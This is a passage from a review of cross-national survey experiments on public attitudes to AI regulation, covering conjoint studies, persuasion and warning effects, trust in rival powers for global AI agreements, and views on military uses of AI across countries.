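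Ehret reports a privacy effect of −3 points in Chile, which may be a misprint for about −0.3. The reported p-value of 0.95 implies an estimate very close to zero, and the reported gap between Germany and Chile is 22 points, whereas an effect of −3 would make it 25. If the figure is a misprint, Chileans were indifferent to whether an algorithm shared their data, and there is no sign that they wanted it to.

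Ehret also calculated how people would judge complete algorithms, which shows how they weigh ethical concerns against jobs. One hypothetical algorithm had every ethical fault: it shared data without consent, discriminated, chose between people and money, and was impossible to understand. Even when it created jobs and put none at risk, people in no country were less likely than average to prohibit it. People in Germany were more likely to, and there was weaker evidence of the same in Britain.

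The other algorithm had no ethical faults. When it threatened jobs and created none, Germans were still less likely than average to prohibit it, while British, Chilean, Indian and Chinese respondents were about average. In China and India, it drew clearly fewer prohibitions than average only if it both created jobs and posed little risk to existing ones. In Britain and Germany, one of these benefits was enough. Ethical soundness therefore increased tolerance of the algorithm more in the two European countries than elsewhere.

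Differences in recruitment, as well as small samples, weaken the comparison between countries. A British university's own panels supplied the British, Chilean and Indian respondents, but the Germans came from the commercial platform Clickworker and the Chinese from another, Microworkers. Germany has the strongest effects on three of the four features in the table. If people who do small paid tasks online attend more closely to the details than members of a university panel, the platform could explain part of Germany's larger effects.

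### Regulation rather than prohibition

Ehret's respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so the results show which features make a ban more attractive but not how many people want bans.

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, gave respondents an alternative to the forced choice. They showed about 1,400 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States four AI systems each, drawn at random from a list of 48, and asked whether each system should be banned, regulated or left alone. By the researchers' classification, the AI Act prohibits ten of the systems, such as software that infers students' emotions in class. It imposes strict requirements on 26, including systems that decide who gets promoted, and mostly leaves alone the other 12, such as a tool that summarises books.

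Participants in Lima and colleagues' study saw moderate risk in all 48 AI systems and wanted all of them regulated, including a book summariser and an emotion detector. Most opposed outright bans, which matches the American preference for standards over bans in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Lima and colleagues report that the main conclusions were the same in all four countries.

This is good evidence that Americans resemble people in large EU countries on the choice between regulation and prohibition, but weaker evidence about any particular system. The 349 Americans rated four systems each, so about 29 rated any one of the 48, too few to detect a difference between countries on, say, software that predicts crime. The four countries are also all rich democracies. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the United States and Germany likewise had similar attitudes to safety, and the large gaps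 were elsewhere.

### Self-driving cars in three countries

A third conjoint experiment covers only self-driving cars. In *Multidimensional preference for technology risk regulation*, Hemesath and Tepe (2024) asked 1,188 Americans, 1,135 Japanese and 1,174 Germans to choose between sets of rules that varied in six ways, including safety standards, the manufacturer's liability for accidents, data protection and whether a human had to supervise the car.

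In all three countries, people wanted stricter safety rules and more legal responsibility for manufacturers. The countries differed somewhat over privacy and whom a car should protect in an accident, but Hemesath and Tepe found no systematic gap between them and concluded that common international standards might be possible. Political beliefs and attitudes to technology made little difference to the answers.

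*Multidimensional Preferences for Regulating Self-Driving Cars*, an earlier conference summary by Hemesath and Tepe, reports that the countries did differ on who should approve the cars. Japanese and German respondents preferred a public authority, while Americans most liked an independent body of experts. This may help explain the seven-country results. Lundgren and Tallberg offered only governments and technology firms, and the American preference for governments was half the size of the German one. Some Americans may have preferred experts and chosen the less bad of the two options. RAND's American respondents similarly favoured partnerships and "none of the above" over any single institution.

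The same researchers, Hemesath and Tepe, also asked about the trade-off between safety and industry, apparently using the same people, since the three samples are exactly the same sizes in both studies. In *Corporate Interest vs. Public Safety in the Admission of Self-Driving Cars*, each person rated one of four statements from 0 to 10. One said that the state should approve self-driving cars quickly to strengthen the domestic car industry. Another said that the safety of other road users must come first. The other two included the downside, calling for quick approval "even if" it endangered others, or safety first "even if" it hurt the industry.

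In all three countries, mentioning the danger reduced support for quick approval, but mentioning the harm to industry did not change support for safety, even though each country has a large car industry. This asymmetry is consistent with the strong safety effect in the American and German samples of the seven-country study. Those are the only two countries in both projects, so the evidence on cars does not cover the places where the safety effect was weak.

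### The four countries in both studies

Both main experiments included Germany, the United Kingdom, India and China. The experiments were run six years apart, and respondents judged rules in one and algorithms in the other, but the order of the countries can still be compared.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation, Lundgren and Tallberg | Data without consent, Ehret | Discrimination, Ehret | New jobs, Ehret |
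|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +14 | +10 | −14 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +22 | +17 | −13 |
| India | +3.0 | +8 | +2 | −7 |
| China | +1.3 | +9 | +4 | −13 |

Respondents in Britain and Germany reacted strongly to possible harms in both studies, and those in India and China reacted weakly. But Chinese respondents valued new jobs as much as German and British respondents did.

Together, the two studies suggest an explanation for the near-even split between safety and innovation in China. Many respondents probably associate "technological innovation" with jobs and growth, and "people's safety against AI harms" with protection from things like data misuse and unfair treatment. If Chinese respondents value innovation as highly as Germans do but worry less about AI harms, their choices between the two would be close to even. Nobody has tested this directly, since Lundgren and Tallberg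 did not ask what people understood by innovation. A replication with a few open questions would show whether Chinese respondents associate the word with jobs more often than Germans do.

The agreement between the two studies is less reassuring because both could share an error. The Indian respondents in each were far better educated than Indians in general. In the seven-country data, the well-educated, well-paid professionals who cared less about safety also preferred government rules more strongly, by 8.6 points. Both panels could therefore underestimate how much Indians care about harm. Weighting corrects for this only to the extent that the few less-educated people on each panel resemble those outside it.

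### Income, values and the AI industry

Several country traits could produce this pattern. The table lists the seven countries in order of their safety effect, along with the traits that Lundgren and Tallberg used to choose them.

| Country | Safety effect | Income group | Regime | Top ten in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | High | Liberal democracy | Yes |
| Germany | +21.0 | High | Liberal democracy | Yes |
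| United States | +16.8 | High | Liberal democracy | Yes |
| South Africa | +14.2 | Upper-middle | Liberal democracy | No |
| Brazil | +9.3 | Upper-middle | Electoral democracy | No |
| India | +3.0 | Lower-middle | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| China | +1.3 | Upper-middle | Closed autocracy | Yes |

Both main studies favour income as the explanation for the differences between countries, since people in poorer economies may put material gains ahead of precaution. Ehret draws on the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people turn from material to non-material concerns as societies grow richer. The three richest countries have the largest safety effects, but income alone cannot explain why the effects range from 1.3 to 14.2 points across China, Brazil and South Africa, which are in the same income group.

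The order of the countries fits their political systems better, with the four liberal democracies first, followed by the electoral democracy, the electoral autocracy and the closed autocracy. If the order were unrelated to regime, the countries would line up this way about once in 210 times. However, anyone who checks enough traits of seven countries will find one that fits their order. Lundgren and Tallberg did not propose a mechanism, but there are at least two possibilities. Citizens of democracies may hear more public argument about the harms of technology, and respondents in autocracies may be reluctant to endorse a label that implies something is unsafe.

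Differences in values may also explain why reactions vary between countries. Ehret ranks the five countries from most to least post-materialist as the United Kingdom, Germany, Chile, India and China, and reactions to discrimination roughly follow that order. Reactions to data misuse do not, because Chile ranks third on the index but last on privacy. A competing explanation is uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how uncomfortable people in a culture are with the unknown, on which Germany ranks high. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) examines how uncertainty avoidance relates to perceptions of AI risk and regulatory preferences in Europe.

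Perceived risk may link several of these traits to people's choices. Respondents who saw AI as a risk cared more about safety, and the Chinese were the most optimistic of the seven publics. But Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all the countries when they compared worried and unworried people. The unworried group contains more Chinese respondents, so part of its weaker preference for safety may be due to other differences between China and the rest, not to optimism. Comparing only worried people in each country would help separate the two explanations. If worried Chinese respondents chose safety about as often as worried Germans, perceived risk would explain much of the gap.

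A country's place in the AI industry explains the other two features better than it explains safety. Brazil and South Africa, the only two countries outside the top ten, were also the only two that leaned towards technology firms. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's suggestion that people turn to companies where the state is poorly equipped. Trust explains this less well, because Indians and South Africans both trusted companies much more than their government, but of the two only South Africans leaned towards company rules.

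China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries where people did not prefer international rules to national ones. Comparing the United States with Germany and Britain, which share its income group and regime type, gives some support to the idea that this is because it leads in AI. The American preference for international rules was 3.8 points weaker than the German one and 3.0 points weaker than the British one, though only the gap with Germany is clearly larger than chance would produce. But Americans may have been wary of international agreements long before AI. In the pooled data, people with nationalist attitudes had essentially no preference between national and international rules, so general views about sovereignty could produce the same result.

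Seven countries are too few to choose between these explanations. India is the only lower-middle-income country in the study and also the only electoral autocracy, so no statistical method could separate the effects of income and regime. Ehret's study covers five countries, but only Chile is new, and the questions were different. Adding countries where the explanations predict different results would be more informative. Vietnam, for example, is a one-party state without leading AI developers. If people there preferred international rules, that would support the AI industry as the reason for the Chinese result, while a preference for national rules would support the regime.

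### What a frontier AI version would have to vary

Neither main study varied a rule for the most capable AI systems, and Lima and colleagues left out the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. No participant in these experiments chose between safety tests before release, licences, pauses and a required off switch.

The results still suggest that American findings on frontier AI are most doubtful abroad when they concern proposals for a national licensing agency or an international treaty. Support for these proposals depends on who makes the rule and at what level, the two features for which an American sample poorly predicted opinion elsewhere. People in many countries probably share Americans' support for protection from powerful systems, though that support may be much weaker in China and India.

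A frontier version could keep the author and level attributes and replace the purpose with one of five measures (tests, a licence, a pause, an off switch or no new rule). With 2,000 respondents per country each judging nine pairs, each measure would appear in about 7,200 proposals per country. If the samples needed little weighting, the margin of error for a difference between two countries would be about 3 points, after allowing for the similarity of each person's answers. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the nearly 14-point one between Americans and Indians on safety. In India, uneven weights would more than double the standard error, so the design would miss small differences there.

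## Arguments and warnings meant to change support for regulation

Conjoint experiments measure which features people want a rule to have. Campaigners, politicians and companies try to change how much regulation people want by warning about AI or about the downsides of controlling it.

### Arguments for and against rules

Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* tests arguments in the most varied set of countries. Between April and August 2024, they surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, or ways to regulate it without the government. The rules in the survey concerned data privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers.

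All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in many of these areas and in most of the countries. In most areas, arguments about the costs of regulation had the largest effect, and they reduced support.

These findings appear only in a conference abstract, which gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or separate results for each country. "Most" of six countries means at least four. The abstract does not identify the exceptions, where an argument may have had no effect or may have backfired. It also does not show whether the cost argument lowered support as much in China as in Germany.

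An earlier experiment gives more detail on how cost arguments work, though only within the European Union. Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland in March and April 2023. They asked about six policies, such as giving trade unions or workers more say over new technology at work. Each respondent read one of four versions:

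- the policy alone
- the policy, with a statement that it could protect threatened workers or small businesses
- the policy, with a statement that it could harm the economy or consumers
- the policy, with both statements

The economic warning lowered support, while the statement about protection raised it slightly. The two effects were additive, so people who read both statements were less supportive than people who read neither. Kuo and Gallego describe the results as very similar across the five countries.

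The protective argument may have been weaker partly because some of the policies already implied it. One would make it harder for firms to adopt machines that cut jobs or pay, so telling people that it could protect workers adds little. A warning about economic growth gives them something new to consider.

People's tolerance for job losses also depends on the benefits that come with them. In the 11-country survey described earlier, Social Europe reports that support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when the technology also created new jobs. This pattern held on average across the political spectrum. Respondents were apparently all asked about all three scenarios, so they may have adjusted their answers to look consistent.

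### The same speech in the United States, Germany and Italy

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) published results for each country in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024 and showed most of them a short speech by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two, and a control group read no speech.

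Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The table shows by how many percentage points each speech raised or lowered that share, with standard errors in brackets.

| Country | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −5.7 (2.1) | +2.8 (2.1) | +6.3 (2.1) |
| Germany | −2.4 (2.2) | +0.3 (2.2) | +2.7 (2.3) |
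| Italy | +0.4 (2.0) | +8.5 (2.0) | +10.8 (2.0) |
| All three, pooled | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |

The pessimistic speech had a positive estimated effect on demand for intervention in all three countries, but the German estimate is compatible with no effect. Fisher's version of the sign-generalisation test, applied to these estimates, supports a positive effect in at least two of the countries. For the optimistic speech, it supports a negative effect in only one. A study run only in the United States would have found that both speeches worked, but the optimistic one had no detectable effect in Italy.

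Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country. However, Italy and Germany are 8.1 points apart for the pessimistic speech, with a p-value of about 0.008 in the estimate-comparison test. Adjusting for all nine comparisons (three speeches and three pairs of countries) raises the p-value to about 0.07. The countries may therefore differ in how strongly they respond, but the evidence is borderline.

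The question about intervention is also vague, because someone who wants subsidies for AI could answer yes. When respondents chose specific policies, a tax on robots was still clearly more popular after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. But support for constraints on big technology companies, which included stronger regulation of AI and social media, was higher after each speech in each country, although several of the nine increases were too small to distinguish from zero. Reading any speech about AI may have made people more willing to choose this kind of policy.

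None of the speeches made people more willing to sign a petition about AI. About 45% of the control group were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The optimistic speech reduced this share by 3 percentage points and the balanced speech by 3.5, while the pessimistic speech had no clear effect. The reductions appeared in all three countries but were statistically significant only in the United States. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition.

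Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people, and the standard error of an effect was about 2.5 points. The follow-up could probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but would usually have missed one that had shrunk to 3 points.

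Dropouts are a further weakness. People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and those who quit at this point were more often young or less educated. The control group did not have to pass such a test, so the groups were no longer exactly comparable. Reweighting the groups to match did not weaken the results.

*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports an experiment in which news about technology's effect on work also changed support for AI regulation only modestly on average.

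### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, either all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content rather than style.

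The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses.

| Belief | Study 1, US | Study 2, US and UK | Study 3, US |
|---|---|---|---|
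| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harms would have a big impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

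The third study is precise enough to rule out a large distraction effect among its participants. Its published unadjusted p-value implies a standard error of about 0.15 for the effect on perceived impact, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.13 to +0.35 on a ten-point scale.

The only sign of distraction came from the study that included Britons. If its American half had responded like the Americans in Study 3, the British effect would have to be:

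2 × (−0.42) − 0.11 = −0.95

That would be a large drop in Britain alone. But the study designs also differed, since participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each type in Study 2 and all the statements in Study 3. Chance could also explain some of the gap.

Even separate British and American estimates would be imprecise. With four equal groups, each country had about 375 people per group. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error for the difference between the two countries' effects would be about 0.5 points, which is larger than the pooled effect.

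Agreement between the two countries would show that a result does not depend on something peculiar to the United States, such as its party system. But Britons and Americans share a language and much of their news and entertainment, and both live in rich democracies. Under the range assumption, two such similar countries cover a narrow range, so they support few predictions about countries as different as India or China.

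The published results also concern beliefs about risk rather than support for regulation. People could become more worried about extinction without wanting stricter rules, for example if they doubt that a law could prevent it.

### A message test by campaigners

The Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI risks, tested more directly what might move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

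Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

All of these respondents lived in the United States. The same paper also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. That survey measured concerns and identified groups of people who might take political action, but it did not include the message test, so the paper has no ranking of the messages from the other four countries.

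The method also compares messages without measuring how much they persuade people. There was no control group to show how much any message changed support, and people may misjudge what would persuade them. If four messages raised support for regulation by 8, 6, 5 and 3 points, the last might lose every comparison despite raising support.

A theme's results can also depend heavily on a single message. One message about a chatbot acting as a therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk had only three messages, so a better one might have changed that theme's position too.

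Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilise the public to demand policies that reduce AI risks. They recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms instead of extinction, and their message test supports that advice. Their aim is a good reason for researchers with no campaign to repeat the test with other wording, though it does not make the ranking wrong. The test was also run before the attack on Hugging Face and the public warnings of 2026, which may have made catastrophic risks seem less abstract.

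### High support leaves less room for persuasion

An argument can look weaker in one country than in another simply because support in the first is already near its ceiling. Suppose an argument for a rule multiplies the odds of support by 1.5 everywhere, and an argument against it divides them by 1.5. (Odds are the number of supporters for each non-supporter, so 80% support is odds of 4.)

| Support at the start | After the argument for | After the argument against |
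|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% (+10) | 40% (−10) |
| 80% | 86% (+6) | 73% (−7) |
| 90% | 93% (+3) | 86% (−4) |

The argument for the rule would be equally strong in the first and third countries if measured by the relative change in the odds of support, but three times as strong in the first if measured in percentage points.

A ceiling makes a real effect harder to detect but does not reverse it. With 1,000 people in each group, the 10-point increase would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero and the 3-point increase about 2.5. The 3-point increase would be significant in most surveys but not all, so a ceiling in one country can make a sign-generalisation test fail.

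Ceiling effects matter in experiments on AI regulation because many people already support it. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support in all seven countries they studied. Average support in China was 5.59 out of 7, so an argument for regulation could raise it by at most 1.41 points, while an argument against could lower it by up to 4.59.

This asymmetry may help explain why arguments about cost had the largest effects in Gallego and Kuo's study, but it cannot be a general rule. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 64% of participants had wanted intervention and 36% had not, so the optimistic speech had more room to change support. Yet the pessimistic speech had the larger effect. It raised support by 6.7 points, nearly a fifth of the 36%, while the optimistic speech lowered support by 2.6 points, about 4% of the 64%.

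Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about a policy on which opinion is more divided. About 86% of American voters agreed with a required off switch, but only 48% of adults chose a pause over continued development, so arguments have more room to raise or lower support for a pause. Support should be well away from 0% and 100% in every country, and a small pilot can check this.

### Prior exposure, trust and party politics

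A control group that reads nothing may still have heard the argument on the news, in which case the experiment measures the effect of hearing it again. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 poll in which 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

A warning based on that news would probably affect them less than it would affect people hearing it for the first time. An American experiment could therefore underestimate the warning's effect in a country where fewer people had followed the news. The results from Battiston and colleagues fit this account, because the speeches mostly persuaded people who had held the opposite view. The pessimistic speech, for instance, raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists.

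Using AI may also affect how people respond to warnings about it. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain direct experience of generative AI. This made them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policies, but did not increase their sense of personal risk. Familiarity with AI could therefore make warnings about losing one's own job less effective without reducing demand for government help.

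An argument's effect may also depend on who makes it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed Americans positive or negative texts about AI's environmental effects, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. Negative texts raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and positive ones lowered it by 4.2, though the second effect was not quite statistically significant. The messenger made little difference. But the study did not test governments or companies as messengers, so it is weak evidence about messengers whom one country trusts and another does not.

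American messengers are an obvious example. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe are generally more willing than other Europeans to trust the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center. In Nigeria, 82% of young adults trust it to do so, compared with 65% of older ones. After Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026, Chinese officials described his proposal as an American-led effort to contain their country. A warning that sounds like a concession from an industry leader in California may therefore sound like a threat in Beijing. (The next section covers messages about rival powers, along with the work on treaties by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*.)

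Party politics can reverse the direction of an effect even when individuals respond identically everywhere. Suppose that when a party endorses an AI rule, support rises by 6 points among its voters and falls by 6 points among its opponents. The average effect is:

6 × (share who support the party − share who oppose it)

If a party's endorsement raises support for a regulation by 6 percentage points among its supporters and lowers it by 6 among its opponents, the overall effect depends on the size of each group. The effect is zero if 45% of the public support the party and 45% oppose it, +2.4 points if 60% support it and 20% oppose it, and −2.4 points if 20% support it and 60% oppose it. An American experiment on Donald Trump's opposition to new AI rules would also have no exact equivalent in Germany, where several parties compete and coalitions govern.

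Party cues also matter outside the United States, at least on another issue. *Partisan cueing and preferences for fiscal integration in the European Union* (2025) reports an experiment on joint EU debt in five European countries, in which endorsements from both people's own party and opposing parties affected their views. Battiston and colleagues avoided party cues by using a fictitious politician with no stated party. This made the speeches comparable across countries, but voters usually know which party a real speech comes from.

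None of these obstacles is unique to experiments on arguments. In the seven-country conjoint, preferences for government and international rules also changed direction between countries. No argument's effect has clearly done so in the experiments that published separate national results, but those experiments covered only rich Western democracies. Gallego and Kuo's national estimates for China and India would be a much harder test.

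## International agreements, rival powers and military AI

A warning about job losses means roughly the same thing to an American, a German and an Indian, but the meaning of a proposal that "the US leads" depends on the reader's country. Americans who read it are judging their own government, Chinese respondents are judging a rival's, and Japanese respondents are judging an ally's. An experiment that names countries therefore gives each public a different treatment, and an American sample is a poor guide to how others will respond.

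Pew Research Center found that in every country it surveyed outside the United States, people with a favourable view of America were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The effect of naming the United States in a Turkish survey would therefore depend on how popular America was at the time.

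### A global AI agreement in six countries

Gallego and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment on global AI agreements that varied who writes the proposal. Between June and August 2024, the polling firm Respondi surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, about three times as many people as Lundgren and Tallberg reached. Respondents chose between pairs of proposed agreements with four attributes:

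- the number of participating countries (40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195)
- who leads the proposal (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil)
- enforcement (global, multilateral, domestic or none)
- focus (user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or general risk)

In the pooled sample, respondents cared most about broad participation. They also preferred UN leadership and some form of enforcement. They favoured agreements on user data, even though they ranked weapons and job losses as their top concerns about AI. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect international governance to work better for privacy. Asking only about concerns would have given a misleading picture of which agreement people would choose.

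An agreement among 160 countries is equally broad for respondents in Berlin and Beijing, but the leadership options are much less comparable. The table groups these options by what they probably mean to each public. The choice of rivals is a judgement, because the experiment did not ask respondents whom they saw as rivals.

| Public | Led by their own side | Led by a likely rival |
|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | China |
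| China | China | United States |
| India | India and Brazil | China |
| Germany | European Union | Unclear |
| Japan | None | China |
| United Kingdom | None | Unclear |

Pooling the countries can hide opposite reactions. Suppose that an experiment covers only Americans and Chinese, in equal numbers, and finds these marginal means (the numbers are invented):

| Leader | Americans | Chinese | Pooled |
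|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.475 |
| United Nations | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| European Union | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| India and Brazil | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

In the pooled column, American and Chinese leadership look about equally unpopular, although each public strongly prefers its own country to the other. The United Nations ranks first in that column but not in either country. Gallego and colleagues say that UN leadership was "preferred across countries", which could mean that people in each country preferred it or that the average respondent in the pooled sample did.

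Even results reported separately for each country can be misread. If all five leaders appear equally often, their marginal means in any country must average 0.5. If Americans choose Chinese-led proposals only 40% of the time, the other four leaders must average (2.5 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.525, even when Americans have no opinion about any of them. A score above 0.5 for the United Nations may therefore reflect dislike of a rival rather than enthusiasm for the United Nations. Comparing the United Nations with the European Union avoids this problem, because neither is a rival power to most of these publics.

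The samples are large enough to show whether the effect of American or Chinese leadership differs between countries. Each person apparently judged six proposals, so a country with a sixth of the respondents would supply about 9,000 proposals for each leader. The margin of error for a difference between two countries would be about 1.5 points, before any allowance for weights or clustering. However, the written conclusions concern the pooled sample, and Gallego and colleagues list differences between countries as a subject for further work. Their conclusions support broad membership and enforcement as features that appeal to the average respondent, but they do not settle in which countries American or Chinese leadership makes a proposal more popular and in which it makes it less popular.

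### Trust in rival powers

Surveys of trust suggest where those changes are likely. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compares parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. According to an earlier abstract, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), the question was about trust to lead global AI governance.

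In both the United States and China, people trust their own government most and their rival's least. Li's finding therefore replicates if researchers describe it that way, but not if they describe it as people trusting the American government most.

Li also found that people who saw AI as good for society, or who supported international cooperation, trusted all the actors more, including the rival. He suggests that messages about shared benefits could narrow the gap in trust. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are trusting by nature may be more positive about AI, cooperation and foreign governments.

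*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey that shows how trust in the two powers varies elsewhere. Between late January and early March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries, asking them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they trusted each power to behave responsibly in the world.

| Public | Trust in the United States | Trust in China | Difference |
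|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.64 | 2.90 | +1.74 |
| Taiwan | 4.02 | 2.85 | +1.17 |
| France | 2.76 | 2.51 | +0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 2.92 | 2.67 | +0.25 |
| Finland | 2.92 | 2.80 | +0.12 |
| Germany | 2.61 | 2.59 | +0.02 |
| Italy | 3.01 | 3.14 | −0.13 |
| Spain | 3.07 | 3.59 | −0.52 |
| China | 3.22 | 6.17 | −2.95 |

If an American experiment found that people prefer a US-led agreement to a Chinese-led one, and trust drives that preference, the effect should also appear in Taiwan, almost vanish in Germany, Finland and Italy, and reverse in Spain and China. The American result would then be a poor predictor of opinion even in European countries allied with the US.

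The table has two weaknesses as a forecast. It measures trust in a country to behave responsibly, which is not the same as wanting that country to lead an AI agreement. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their own government, which would inflate the 6.17.

### Messages about an arms race

In their 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether messages about competition with China change what Americans want. They describe the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

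- a nationalist article, in which a senior National Security Council official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- an article on the risk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- an article on the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then judged two policies, each with a stated drawback. The United States could invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, or it could cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

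Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not significantly raise support for cooperation. Americans weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Turning people against military investment would therefore not necessarily increase their support for a treaty.

The single positive result is weak evidence, because six independent tests (three articles for each of two policies) would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time even if no article had any effect. The Musk and Hawking articles both warned of war but differed in messenger and moral appeal, so the experiment cannot show why only one of them worked. It also cannot show that their effects differed.

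Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey Chinese respondents about cooperation with the United States, but no one seems to have run a matched repetition of the arms race experiment, in China or anywhere else. A Chinese version would be hard to run because researchers would need a Chinese equivalent of the National Security Council official. They would also have to decide which country to describe as ahead, since staying ahead and catching up are different arguments. In another part of the American survey, respondents rated the AI research of either the United States or China, chosen at random. About 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52% rated Chinese research that highly. Many Americans who read about staying ahead of China may have doubted that their country was ahead.

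Perceptions of the race have also changed since 2018. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people, in which China ranked ahead of the United States on AI capability in 11 of 15 countries. Any repetition abroad would therefore need a new American sample for comparison.

Another American survey, conducted by Brookings in about 2018, referred to "adversaries" instead of naming a country. It found that 30% of adult internet users thought AI should be developed for warfare, but 45% thought the United States should do so if its adversaries already were. If the same people answered both questions, the second may have prompted some to change their answer, so the 15-point gap is not a clean treatment effect. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) also examines the role of external threats, in a study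 of 2,500 Americans that includes an experiment. Jungherr and colleagues cite it for a link between perceived competition and support for military AI. Neither study shows whether people outside the United States respond in the same way.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about military AI. All respondents rated the same six scenarios from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so the study was not an experiment. The scenarios ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

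The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in all nine countries. The table compares it with a scenario in which AI suggests attack options during combat.

| Public | AI suggests attack options | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | −0.65 |
| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | −0.56 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | −0.52 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | −0.51 |
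| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | −0.42 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | −0.36 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | −0.28 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | −0.25 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | −0.22 |

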